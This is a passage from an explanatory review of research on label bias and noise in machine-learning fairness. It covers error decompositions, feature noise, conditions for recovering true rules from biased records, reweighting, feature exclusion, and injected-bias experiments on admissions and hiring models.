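All of these results also assume that the fitted model reflects the share of positives among similar cases. Large neural networks can instead memorise each training label, including the wrong ones. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which such networks fitted an entire training set, whatever proportion of its labels was corrupted, and then did badly on new cases. Standard precautions against memorising reduce the problem but don't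 remove it. The share of wrong labels reported in real datasets ranges from 8.0% to 38.5%, according to the survey.

### Noise, bias and variance in a gap between groups

Wrong labels are only one reason why a model may make more mistakes about one group than another. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, apply the statistical split of expected error into noise, bias and variance to each group separately. For yes-or-no predictions, noise is the error rate of the Bayes-optimal classifier. The typical prediction is the majority vote of models trained on many random samples, and bias is the cost where this vote differs from the optimal prediction. Variance comes from the scatter of individual models around the vote. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

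gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|,

where N, B and V are the average noise, bias and variance in each group. (For yes-or-no predictions the averages contain weights, because a random deviation from a wrong typical prediction makes the answer right.) Each term calls for its own remedy.

| Source of the gap | Typical cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The features predict the outcome less well in one group | Record new features |
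| Bias | The model is too simple to fit both groups | Use a more flexible or different model |
| Variance | One group has too few cases, or more varied ones | Collect more cases, especially from that group |

Chen and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that if the noise differs between groups, a model can have equal expected errors only with new information or with more bias or variance than the Bayes-optimal classifier. For the gap to be zero, the differences in bias and variance must cancel the difference in noise. The Bayes-optimal classifier has no bias or variance, so any model that closes the gap must depart from it. Suppose the lowest possible error rates are 10% in one group and 15% in the other. Without new features, no model can bring the second group below 15%, so equality requires at least 5 extra mistakes per 100 people in the first. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend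 looking for better data before forcing a model to equalise its errors.

One of their case studies uses 32,561 census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, without using gender as a feature. The model missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. It also wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of the lower-earning men and 3.3% of the lower-earning women.

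Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in missed high earners by 40%, so part of the gap came from having too few cases. Chen and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in missed high earners and 8 points in false alarms. They then looked for where the features failed. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations the rates were much closer, at 54.3% and 46.1%. This may be because "manager" covers jobs with very different salaries, in which case more detailed job categories would help.

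The noise term was hard to estimate. One method put the lowest possible error rate between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. Another put it below 4% for men and below 3% for women. Incomes were harder to predict for men under both methods, but the two methods' ranges don't overlap for either sex, so the split between noise and the other terms is rough.

In a study of book reviews, the noise seemed nearly equal for male and female authors. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the results suggested that collecting more of those reviews could eliminate the gap in error between the two groups. For cancer patients in intensive care, however, Chen and colleagues found that more records would probably not help, and they recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead.

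Chen and colleagues state that historical bias in labels is outside the scope of their work. Their "outcome" is the recorded label, which limits what their decomposition can find. The two applicants with a true chance of 0.6 have learned scores of 0.60 and 0.42, so the best rule for the recorded labels accepts people like the first and rejects people like the second. Measured against those labels, its error rates are about 40% and 42%, a gap of only 2 points. Measured against true ability, they are 40% and 60%. Adding features, the suggested remedy for a noise gap, could make matters worse here by helping the model predict the biased decisions more accurately.

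### Noisy features

If a numeric label has random errors that average zero, a linear regression with unlimited data gives the same result as it would without them. Random errors in a feature can change the result however much data there is. Khani and Liang (2019) show in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* that such errors can produce a gap in loss between groups even if the labels are correct, the data are unlimited, and the errors are equally large for everyone.

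A Stanford blog post about the paper explains the result with a city that hires people by exam. A person's score x is their true skill plus a random error, since the same person would do better on some days than on others. Skill varies around the group's mean μ with variance σₛ², and the exam error has variance σₙ². If both follow the normal bell curve, the best estimate of a person's skill is

estimate = (σₛ²x + σₙ²μ) / (σₛ² + σₙ²).

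If the exam is perfect (σₙ² = 0), the estimate equals the score. If the exam is very noisy, the estimate is close to the group mean. If skill and exam error have equal variance, the estimate is halfway between the score and the mean. So two applicants who both score 2, from groups with means of 0 and 1, get ratings of 1.0 and 1.5. The ratings differ because a score of 2 can come from a person with a skill of 2 or from a less skilled person who had a good day. Less skilled people are more common in the group with the lower mean, so a score of 2 is more likely to be due to luck in that group.

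So the two groups face different standards. If the city wants people with a skill above 1, applicants from the group with mean 0 need a score above 2, while applicants from the other group need only a score above 1. A skilled person from the weaker group is less likely to get the job than an equally skilled person from the stronger one. The model minimises total errors, and uses group membership only because it makes up for information the exam doesn't provide.

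Leaving out group membership replaces this unfairness with another. If the groups are equally large, the regression gives everyone who scores 2 a rating of about 1.33. Equally skilled people get the same rating on average, whatever their group. But the model pulls all scores towards the overall mean of 0.5, so it overrates the group with mean 0 by an average of 0.22 and underrates the other group by the same amount. Khani and Liang prove that this trade-off is general in linear regression. Including group membership makes the average rating right for each group but gives equally skilled people from different groups different ratings. Both the error in the group averages and the difference between equally skilled people grow with the noise and with the difference between the group means.

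The result also complicates the rule Stucchio drew from his simulations, that the weight on race shows whether a test is biased. A test that is fair and equally noisy for everyone still produces a non-zero weight on group membership whenever the groups' mean skills differ.

To test this outside the theory, Khani and Liang added equal amounts of random error to the features in three real datasets, on crime in US communities, law students' grades and secondary school pupils' grades. The regressions that did not use group membership increasingly overrated one group and underrated the other in every comparison except that between male and female law students, whose average grades were almost identical. The effect appeared even though the datasets broke several of the proof's assumptions, including that the true relationship is linear.

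Collecting data on more applicants doesn't help, and neither does fitting a separate model for each group. Khani and Liang suggest measuring the same feature several times to estimate and reduce the noise. If each applicant in the example sat four exams with independent errors and averaged 2, the error variance would fall to a quarter and the ratings would be 1.6 and 1.8 instead of 1.0 and 1.5.

Noisy features can also let historical bias into a model even when every label is correct. The blog post mentions that the group with the lower mean might once have been barred from school. Its members are then disadvantaged twice, because fewer of them acquire the skill and those who do get less credit for a good score. If schooling later becomes equal and the means converge, a model that doesn't use group membership stops producing a gap at once, while a model that does use it keeps penalizing the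 group until new data outweigh the old. After nine new batches of data, each as large as the original one, about a tenth of the original penalty remains. Deleting the group column speeds recovery only if the other features don't reveal group membership.

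## When a true rule can be recovered from a biased record

In an earlier example, the model learned a score of 0.42 for a group B applicant whose true chance was 0.6, because the record mislabelled 30% of the able people in that group. A firm that sees only the record can't recover the true chance from this score. A recorded rate of 0.42 fits a true rate of 0.6 with 30% of the able people mislabelled, but it also fits a true rate of 0.42 with none mislabelled. Both explanations predict the same data, so the firm can't tell them apart by collecting more of it. Statisticians call such a true rate "not identifiable". Every correction for label bias therefore depends on an assumption from outside the record.

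Comparing applicants with different features helps only a little. Suppose the recorded rates in group B run from 0.35 for the weakest applicants to 0.63 for the strongest, and the record loses the same share of positives everywhere. That share could be anything from 0 to 37%, since a larger loss would put the true rate for the strongest applicants above 1. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, show algebraically that the problem is general. Slightly changing the assumed features of the true positives and adjusting the error rates to compensate can produce the same observed data.

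Even the meaning of the labels cannot be determined from the data alone. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that swapping the true answers along with their error rates leaves the observed data unchanged. For example, the rate of 0.42 would also arise if 40% of the applicants were able and the managers rejected all of them but hired 70% of the rest. This is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption from outside the data, that managers prefer able applicants.

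Researchers have tried several stronger assumptions. Zhang and colleagues assume that the true chance of a positive follows a logistic curve, which rises from near 0 for the weakest applicants to near 1 for the strongest. If the recorded rate levels off at 0.7, this suggests that 30% of the positives were recorded as negatives. But this correction is wrong if even the strongest applicants have a true chance of only 0.7.

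*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses several imperfect labels for each case. If the labellers' errors are independent given the true answer and the recorded features, the pattern of agreement shows how reliable each labeller is. This assumption fails for managers who share a prejudice and for language models, whose errors tend to coincide. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) has developers write down how they think the bias arose and then trains the model to predict the labels as they were before the bias.

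### Blum and Stangl's model

Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness requirement can undo a bias that nobody has measured, provided that one group's record is right and the groups are alike in certain ways.

In the model, a share r of the population belongs to the disadvantaged group B and the rest to group A. Each group has its own best rule, and both rules accept the same fraction p of their group. Even with correct labels, the rules are imperfect because the features don't fully determine the outcome. For a share η of people in each group, spread evenly over all features, the true outcome is the opposite of the rule's prediction. Group A's record is correct. Group B's record either omits some positives, keeping each with probability β, or mislabels each positive as negative with probability ν.

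Blum and Stangl illustrate missing positives with p = 1/2, η = 1/3 and β = 1/3. For 1,800 members of group B, these values give the following numbers.

| Group B | True positives | True negatives | Positives left in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule accepts | 600 | 300 | 200 |
| True rule rejects | 300 | 600 | 100 |

Among the people the true rule accepts, the record now has 200 positives and 300 negatives. Measured against the record, the true rule makes 400 mistakes (300 negatives accepted and 100 positives rejected). Rejecting everyone in group B makes only 300 mistakes. Ordinary training minimizes mistakes against the record, so it rejects all of group B.

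Now suppose the developers require equal opportunity, checked on the biased record. The true rule meets this requirement because it accepts two thirds of the positives in each group, including 200 of the 300 remaining in B. But a model that rejects everyone in B must also reject all of A's positives. If group A also has 1,800 members, rejecting everyone in it raises the mistakes there from 600 to 900. Over both groups, the true rule makes 1,000 mistakes and rejecting everyone makes 1,200, so training with the requirement finds the true rule.

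Blum and Stangl prove that this works whenever

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0.

The formula measures how many extra mistakes a model makes by rejecting the people the true rule accepts. In group A, a fraction 1 − η of these people are positive and η are negative, so rejecting them adds 1 − 2η mistakes per person. The factor 1 − r is A's share of the population. In group B, (1 − η)β positives remain alongside η negatives. If the negatives outnumber the remaining positives, B's term is below zero and rejecting its members appears to reduce mistakes. The condition therefore requires that rejecting these people adds more mistakes in group A than it appears to remove in group B. In the example with equal groups, the sum is 1/6 − 1/18 = 1/9. It falls to zero when B makes up three quarters of the population.

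The proof shows that any pair of rules that satisfies equal opportunity can be improved until both differ from the true rules in the same direction and by the same amount. The number of mistakes then changes linearly with that amount, so the best choice is either the true rules, rejecting everyone or accepting everyone. The condition rules out rejecting everyone, and accepting everyone is never better when only positives are missing.

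If B is at most half of the population and η is below 1/3, the true rule can be recovered no matter how few of B's positives remain. If η is close to zero, there is little to correct, because ordinary training goes wrong only if β is below η/(1 − η). This threshold is 1/2 in the example but 1/9 when η is 0.1.

For mislabelled positives, the condition is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0.

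The 2 in front of ν is there because a mislabelled positive both leaves the recorded positives and joins the recorded negatives. If the record mislabels two thirds of B's positives instead of omitting them, and η is again 1/3, recovery fails when B makes up three eighths or more of the population.

### Why other corrections succeed or fail

Blum and Stangl also analyse equalized odds, demographic parity and reweighting, which gives some training cases more influence than others. A fairness requirement can recover the true rule only if the true rule satisfies it on the biased record.

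| Correction | B's positives missing | B's positives mislabelled | Both, with B's negatives also missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works if the condition holds | Works if the condition holds | Works under a combined condition |
| Equalized odds | Works under the same condition | Fails | Fails |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Works under the same condition | Fails in general |
| Reweighting | Works | Works | Fails |

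**Equalized odds** can't recover the true rule when positives are mislabelled, because it requires equal false positive rates. Suppose the features predict the outcome perfectly, half of 1,000 people in group B are positive, and the record mislabels 150 of those positives as negative. The true rule accepts these 150, so its recorded false positive rate is 150 in 650, or 23%, in group B and zero in group A, and the requirement excludes it. Positives missing from the record don't cause this problem, since their absence leaves the recorded negatives unchanged.

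**Demographic parity** fails when positives are missing from the record, because their absence changes the share of recorded people the true rule accepts. If half of a group is positive and half of the positives disappear, a perfect rule accepts a third of those who remain. Mislabelling positives removes nobody from the record, so the true rule still accepts the same fraction of each group. Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity is inadequate for mislabelled positives too, but their argument doesn't carry over. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) gives an exact condition for demographic parity, which reduces to the condition for equal opportunity when mislabelling is the only bias. It also lists cases in which demographic parity works with missing positives, but the proof computes acceptance rates over all of group B, including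 the people missing from the record.

**Reweighting** uses group A to measure the bias. In the example with 1,800 people, A has as many positives as negatives, while B's record has 300 positives and 900 negatives. Giving each positive in B a weight of 3 restores the balance, and the true rule again scores best. Group A doesn't have to be large, but the developers must know what kind of bias they face. Blum and Stangl construct a case in which two biases cancel out in the share of positives. Of 1,200 people in B, 300 are positive. Two thirds of the negatives are missing from the record, and half of the positives are mislabeled. The record then shows 150 positives among 600 people, or one quarter, the same share as in group A. Reweighting therefore changes nothing, although half of the people in B whom the true rule accepts now have the wrong label. Equal opportunity still recovers the true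 rule.

Equal opportunity works in all three columns because every recorded positive in group B is truly positive, so a model accepts recorded positives at the same rate as true ones. In the earlier example from Wang and colleagues, some of B's negatives were also labeled positive, and equal opportunity gave the wrong result.

### How far the assumptions can bend

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) tested this idealised model with simulated data in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*. They generated people with three features, put 20% of them in group B, and set η to 0.4. They then removed some of B's positives, trained a model with an equalized odds requirement, and counted how often it agreed with the true rule on new cases.

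The theorem assumes unlimited data, and the model needed a lot even though it had only seven parameters. Averaged over all levels of bias, agreement was 83.7% with 300 training examples, 94.2% with 3,000 and 98.2% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, ordinary training still did better when at most a fifth of B's positives were missing.

Unequal base rates did more damage, which more data can't repair. If η is 0.4 and the true rule accepts half of group B but 80% of group A, it accepts 60% of the positives in B and 86% of those in A, so it fails equal opportunity even on a perfect record. In the simulation with these rates, the model agreed with the true rule for only 42.3% of group B on average. Assuming equal base rates is a form of the "we're all equal" assumption from Friedler and colleagues. Blum and Stangl accept that it is unrealistic in some settings, but cite evidence that groups with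 very different arrest rates commit some offences at similar rates.

The third assumption is that outcomes are equally unpredictable in both groups. Akpinar and colleagues kept η at 0.4 in group A and varied it in group B. Agreement in B fell as the difference between the two values grew, because the true rule again failed the check. Chen and colleagues' case studies suggest that such differences are common in real data.

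Sharma and Deshpande let η vary from person to person, as long as it stays below some maximum under one half and base rates remain equal. The theorem then holds with the maximum in place of η. They also prove that in the original model the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, so this method can't repair a record that violates them.

Their proof shows why the original result is so strong. A fairness requirement in effect shifts the cut-off for each group. In Blum and Stangl's model, everyone's true chance is either η or 1 − η, so any cut-off between these values gives the same decisions. Real applicants can also have chances near the middle, such as 0.45 or 0.55, and a shifted cut-off gets some of them wrong. Sharma and Deshpande therefore let the model decline to decide about these people. They prove that if the best model of this kind satisfies equal opportunity on the true data,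 the original conditions are enough to recover its decisions about everyone else. This is useful if a person can review the undecided cases and there aren't too many.

If every round of record-keeping loses the same share of B's positives, the bias compounds and β shrinks towards zero. Sharma and Deshpande show that the true rule can then be recovered, however many rounds there are, only if B makes up less than (1 − 2η)/(1 − η) of the population, which is one half when η is 1/3.

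All of this concerns groups that need different rules. If the same rule is right for both groups, a model can learn it from group A's correct labels, even without a fairness requirement. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tested this with medical images by mislabelling 25% of one group's positives in the training data. Accuracy did not fall by a statistically significant amount where group membership was hard to predict from the images (an AUC below 90%), but the mislabelled group lost more accuracy where it was easier to predict.

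### Jiang and Nachum's reweighting

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels satisfy some fairness requirement, such as demographic parity, and that a biased labeller violated it while otherwise staying as close to the truth as possible. If closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, then when the requirement is demographic parity, the labeller multiplies the odds of a positive label by a constant factor for each group.

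This assumption differs from random mislabelling and leads to different corrections. For example, either could explain why a true chance of 0.6 appears as 0.42. Under mislabelling, 70% of the positives keep their label, so a recorded rate of 0.63 means a true chance of 0.9. Under Jiang and Nachum's assumption, the odds fell from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 0.42/0.58 = 0.72, a factor of 0.48, so a recorded rate of 0.63 means a true chance of only 0.78. Losing about half of the positives from the record would change the odds in the same way, so the record alone isn't enough to tell such a loss from a labeller of this kind.

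The method starts with equal weights for all training cases. The developers train a model and check whether it meets the fairness requirement. If the model accepts too few people from a group, they raise the weight of that group's positives, lower the weight of its negatives and train again, repeating this until the gap closes. Jiang and Nachum prove that, with the right weights, training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the true ones, but with some kinds of people weighted more heavily than others.

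They compared the method with ordinary training and up to two other corrections on five datasets, using four fairness requirements. The method produced the smallest violation in 15 of the 20 comparisons. On census income data, for example, it reduced the demographic parity violation from 0.117 to 0.004 but raised the error rate from 14.2% to 16.5%. They calculated error against the recorded labels, so the results show that the method makes models fairer by the chosen measure, but not that it recovers the truth.

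In another experiment, Jiang and Nachum did have the true labels. They took images of handwritten digits, picked 20% of the training images at random and labelled them all "2". A model trained on these labels in the ordinary way classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, the reweighted model 96.2%, and a model trained on the true labels 97.9%. To find the weights, they used the fact that one digit in ten should be a 2, which they knew because they had introduced the errors themselves. With loans or arrests, somebody has to choose the corresponding number and justify it.

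### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Besides reweighting cases, developers can change which features the model uses. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving a feature out can be better if the label is a proxy, contrary to the usual advice to include every available feature because training can give useless ones no weight. Their criterion is to exclude a feature if, among people who are alike in the other features, its correlations with the proxy label and the true outcome have opposite signs.

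Their example is a model that predicts rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. Take two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Suppose that where people live has little effect on how much crime they commit. People are arrested for a larger share of their offences where there are more police, so the person from the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences and is less likely to offend again. But this person is more likely to be rearrested, so a model that uses the neighbourhood gives them a higher score when it should give them a lower one.

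Policing does vary in this way. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research that measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the rate of speeding tickets differed between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for actual speeding.

Let Y* be the true outcome, Ỹ the proxy label, X the other features and Z the extra one. Ŷ is the best prediction of Ỹ from X and Z together. Adding Z changes the expected squared error, measured against the truth, by

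E[Var(Ỹ | X)] − E[Var(Ỹ | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ, Y* | X)].

The first two terms add up to the variation in the label that Z explains, which is never negative. Adding Z therefore reduces the error only if the new predictions move with the truth strongly enough for the last term to outweigh that variation. If they move against the truth, the error always grows.

Suppose half of the people with a certain arrest record live in a heavily policed area. Their rearrest and true reoffending rates are both 0.5, while the other half have a rearrest rate of 0.3 and a true reoffending rate of 0.6. A model trained on rearrests without neighbourhood as an input predicts 0.4 for everyone, and its average squared distance from the true reoffending rates is (0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.025. With neighbourhood as an input, the model predicts 0.5 and 0.3, and the average squared distance is (0 + 0.09)/2 = 0.045. The second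 model predicts rearrest better but reoffending worse, and it ranks the two halves in the wrong order.

A feature can make predictions less accurate even if it is unrelated to the truth. In the 30% mislabelling example, a model that uses group membership predicts 0.60 and 0.42 for equally able applicants from the two groups, while a model without it predicts 0.51 for both. The true chance is 0.6 for both, so the second model has half the average squared error. This is the reverse of Stucchio's simulation, where the labels were right and the model needed the race column to correct biased tests. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues confirm the usual advice that more information is better if the label differs from the truth only by independent random error.

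The criterion requires two correlations, but developers can compute only the one with the proxy label. The other is with the true outcome, so they have to determine its sign from what they know about how the record arose. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the criterion to real arrest records, which model was better depended on the link they assumed between neighbourhood and crime. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) tests a related idea on admissions by limiting what a model can learn from an application.

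## Experiments that add a known bias to real data

On an ordinary dataset, it is hard to check whether a correction for label bias works because nobody has the true labels. Some researchers therefore take real records, treat the labels as correct and add a known bias. They train models on the altered labels and compare the predictions with the original labels. They can vary the size and form of the bias while everything else stays the same. The real features also contain subtle clues to gender or race that a simulation with three invented features leaves out.

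The weakness of this design is that the original labels may already be biased, so an experiment on real records shows the effect of the added bias on top of any existing bias. For this reason, Akpinar and colleagues strongly recommend using their bias-injection software only on synthetic data, unless the user thoroughly understands the biases in the real data.

### Admissions scores with an added advantage for men

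In May 2026, Isley, Gaebler and Goel published a detailed experiment of this kind in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Each contained a résumé, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and short essays. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and most scores fell between 10 and 17.

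The researchers treated these scores as the truth. For each applicant, they drew a random number with an average of b, then added it to the score if the applicant was a man or subtracted it if the applicant was a woman. They varied b from 0 to 2.5. At 2.5, a man's new score was on average 5 points higher than that of a woman with the same original score.

They used OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-large to turn each kind of document into a list of numbers, and kept the first 250 numbers of each list. They added some structured data, but no column for gender. They predicted the altered scores with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. Each applicant's prediction came from a model fitted to other applicants.

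To measure how gender affects a prediction, Isley and colleagues borrowed the correspondence experiment from social science. Bertrand and Mullainathan, for example, sent employers job applications that differed only in the name, and applicants called Lakisha or Jamal got significantly fewer callbacks than those called Emily or Greg. For the admissions study, language models produced a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles, words such as "son", and organisations such as sororities, but the transcripts stayed the same. A model's audit bias is the average difference between its predictions for the male and female versions.

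### How much bias a model inherits

Isley and colleagues derive a formula for the audit bias. Take all applicants with the same representation R. Let μ(R) be their average original score and π(R) the share of them who are men. The men's scores rose by b on average and the women's fell by b, so a model that has learned the altered scores perfectly predicts

μ(R) + bπ(R) − b(1 − π(R)) = μ(R) − b + 2bπ(R).

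Replacing the female version of an application with the male version changes both μ and π. Averaged over all applications, this gives

audit bias = baseline bias + 2b × (average π of male versions − average π of female versions).

The baseline bias is what a model trained on the original scores would show. The model inherits the rest from the altered labels. This inherited part equals the gap the researchers added between men's and women's scores, multiplied by how strongly the representation reveals gender. If the representation contains no information about gender, the two averages of π are equal and the inherited part is zero, however large b is.

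In the experiment, the difference in π was 0.91 and the baseline bias was −0.64 ± 0.56. At b = 1 the formula gives −0.64 + 1.82 = 1.18 points in favour of the male version, and at b = 2.5 it gives 3.91 points. The measured audit bias broadly followed the formula. With another embedding model, which was open-source, the difference in π was only 0.67, and the audit bias grew more slowly with b, as the formula predicts. The formula assumes that the added bias depends only on gender, so a prejudice against women in certain fields, for example, would need a different calculation.

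A model trained to predict gender from the embeddings reached an AUC of 99.6%. The researchers then considered a hypothetical programme that admits the fifth of applicants with the highest predicted scores. As b rose, the share of women in the admitted class fell steeply, and it was effectively zero at b = 2.5. The class's average original score also fell, because less qualified men had replaced more qualified women.

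### A gap without biased labels

The negative baseline means that models trained on the original scores favoured the female versions. The officers themselves may have favoured women. Isley and colleagues suggest that omitted variables are another possible reason.

Suppose the officers treat men and women exactly alike and give 2 extra points for public service, which 60% of the women but only 30% of the men have done. If the embedding captures gender but not public service, the best prediction uses gender in its place. Public service adds an average of 1.2 points to the women's scores and 0.6 to the men's, so changing the name on an application from a man's to a woman's raises its predicted score by 0.6. As in Khani and Liang's noisy exam example, the prediction uses group membership to make up for missing information.

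The evidence favours this explanation. When the researchers compared men and women with similar courses, grades, experience and letters, the original scores favoured men by 0.17 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Models given this fuller information also had almost no audit bias. The comparison assumes that the added information is fair. If recommenders praised equally good men and women differently, adjusting for the strength of their letters would hide that bias.

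An audit of a model alone can't tell biased labels from omitted variables, because both make the prediction change with the name. Isley and colleagues point out that omitted variables could also explain why Amazon's abandoned hiring tool penalised the word "women's", a penalty people usually attribute to biased hiring records.

### Removing gender from the representation

Removing gender from the representation might stop it from passing on the bias. The admissions study tests three ways of doing this.

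Orthogonalization adjusts the embedding to remove information about gender. If this fully succeeds, any decision based on the embedding is also independent of gender, so the admitted class has the same proportion of women as the applicant pool. This outcome, called demographic parity, holds back qualified women if the women in the pool are stronger on average. In the experiment, the researchers made each number in the embedding uncorrelated with gender. The resulting models still had a moderate audit bias and admitted a class with lower original scores than the best method did. Isley and colleagues add that the practice might count as illegal gender balancing in the United States.

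Redaction removes the cues from the text before the embedding step, for example by replacing "he" with "they" and names with a placeholder. The male and female versions of an application then become identical, so the audit bias has to be zero. But a model could still predict the applicants' gender from embeddings of the redacted documents with an AUC of 81.3%. The remaining clues are statistical regularities in the text that no list of gendered words covers. A model can use them to reproduce the bias in the labels, and the audit won't detect it because it changes only the listed cues.

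Marginalization leaves the documents unchanged and averages the predictions for the male and female versions of each application. This also makes the audit bias zero, but it removes every effect of the gender cues, including the one that compensates for missing information. At b = 0 the ordinary models favoured the female versions, apparently because gender was a proxy for real qualifications that the embedding had missed. Averaging removed this compensation and so penalised women. Marginalized models generally did better than orthogonalized or redacted ones, but they still admitted substantially fewer women, and a less academically prepared class, than models based on a rubric.

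### Scoring applications against a rubric

Isley and colleagues propose building a representation from only what the admissions officers consider relevant, instead of taking gender out of one that contains nearly everything. They began with the officers' scoring guide and listed the information it requires. When a preliminary model disagreed sharply with the officers about an applicant, the researchers asked the officers what was missing from the list.

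The final rubric has 396 items, none of which are gender or other demographic features. Transcripts supply 335 items, such as grades in microeconomics and the number of advanced mathematics courses. Another 39 come from the letters, 14 from the essays and 8 from the résumé. A language model reads the documents and fills in the values, and a ridge regression predicts the score from them.

A model could predict gender from the rubric with an AUC of only 61.7%. Changing the names and pronouns hardly altered most of the rubric values, so the audit bias stayed near zero at every level of b. The rubric models also admitted the classes with the best gender balance and the highest original scores across the whole range of b. They were competitive but not always best on two other measures of quality, earlier grades and standardised test results.

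The rubric models had the smallest errors against the original scores, but models that used the embeddings, with or without the rubric, had smaller errors against the altered scores used as training labels. At b = 2.5, for instance, a model that can infer gender predicts the altered scores more accurately by adding about 2.5 points for men and subtracting about 2.5 for women, but these adjustments are errors when measured against the original scores. If the officers judge applicants almost entirely on what is in the rubric, the embedding adds little information about the original scores and a great deal about the bias. This is an example of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' result that leaving out features can improve predictions of the truth.

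A programme with only the altered scores would have drawn the opposite conclusion, because the models that had best learned to disadvantage women would have scored highest on the usual test on held-out cases.

### How far the admissions result reaches

The comparison favoured the rubric because its items came from the same guide that the officers used to produce the "true" scores. If the guide omits something that matters for success, the rubric probably omits it too, and the comparison can't show this. Isley and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a different outcome, first-year grades in quantitative courses among students who enrolled in 2024. They added a bias to the grades, and rubric models again selected students with higher real grades than embedding models did. These grades exist only for people the programme admitted, so this check has a selective labels problem.

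The result also held with other kinds of regression and when the added bias favoured white applicants. However, the race experiment covered only domestic applicants and included no audit. All the data come from one programme. A field where experts can't say what they are looking for would be a harder test.

The rubric protects much less when the bias favours something on its list. In another version of the experiment, the researchers raised the scores of applicants who had majored in business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowered everyone else's. The rubric models still had almost no audit bias and admitted more women than the embedding models. But they learned to overvalue these majors, which badly distorted their predictions. As the advantage grew, the original scores of the class they admitted fell, eventually below those of the class the embedding models chose.

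Leaving out group membership also has a drawback when it carries useful information. The paper's examples are medical risks that differ between groups and affirmative action policies that deliberately take group membership into account.

### Redaction in other hiring experiments

Redaction looks better in experiments on a set of 24,000 artificial job applicants. The dataset, FairCVdb, combines short biographies with invented qualifications. Its creators scored each applicant with a formula that ignores gender, then made a second set of scores biased against women. In *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) trained models on both sets of scores and shortlisted the 500 applicants with the highest predicted scores. They represented the biographies with BERT, an early language model.

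| Training | Women on the shortlist | Share of the truly best 500 found |
|---|---|---|
| Fair scores | 51.4% | 78.2% |
| Biased scores | 30.6% | 71.2% |
| Biased scores, gendered words masked | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Biased scores, adversarial learning | 45.8% | 83.0% |

Peña and colleagues chose which words to mask by finding those that most affected the biased model's predictions. These included obvious gender markers such as "husband", but also "children" and "family", which were influential only for women in some occupations. Masking these words restored near parity. Adversarial learning trains a second model to predict gender from the first model's internal representation, and adjusts that representation to make the prediction fail. Like orthogonalization, this pushes decisions towards demographic parity. The push towards parity was harmless here because the fair scores are balanced between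 men and women, but in the admissions pool it lowered the quality of the class. The 83.0% is surprisingly high because it exceeds even the result of training on fair scores. Peña and colleagues think the method made the model rely more on the other features, but they did not try it on the fair scores, so the gain may have little to do with removing bias.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) used the same dataset with nine embedding models. A model predicted gender correctly from the original biographies and qualifications for 97% to 99.5% of the applicants. After they removed names, pronouns and titles, it was still right for 75% to 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Text-embedding-3-large, the model used in the admissions study, gave the highest figure.

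They also trained models on the biased scores and checked how many of the 100 truly best applicants were among the 100 with the highest predictions. With the original biographies, the models found 90% to 98% of the men in this group but only 35% to 47% of the women. With the redacted biographies, they found 78% to 86% of the men and 61% to 71% of the women. Redaction reduced the gap more than adversarial learning did for nearly all embedding models, but did not close it.

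These results fit the admissions study, in which redaction removed the obvious cues and left subtler ones behind. How much bias remains probably depends on the text, since a short biography contains fewer clues than a full application with essays and three letters.

### Fairness requirements judged against both sets of labels

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) used records of defendants from one Florida county, treated the recorded reoffending within two years as the true labels, and added a bias to them. They then trained a series of models with increasing pressure towards demographic parity, which means equal acceptance rates across groups. The fairer models were less accurate when measured against the biased labels, which is the familiar trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but more accurate when measured against the original labels.

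Wick and colleagues got this result after removing cases until both groups had the same base rate. In the full dataset, where the base rates differ, the fairness requirement reduced accuracy even against the original labels when little label bias had been added. It improved accuracy only when the added bias was large. So the apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy can be an artefact of biased test labels, but it can also be real.

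In a further experiment on simulated data, the researchers also left some of one group's positive cases out of the training sample. Methods that enforced parity on that sample overcorrected and disadvantaged the other group. A method that enforced parity on a separate, representative set of unlabelled cases stayed close to parity. Unlike the others, it did not rely on the biased sample to compare the groups.

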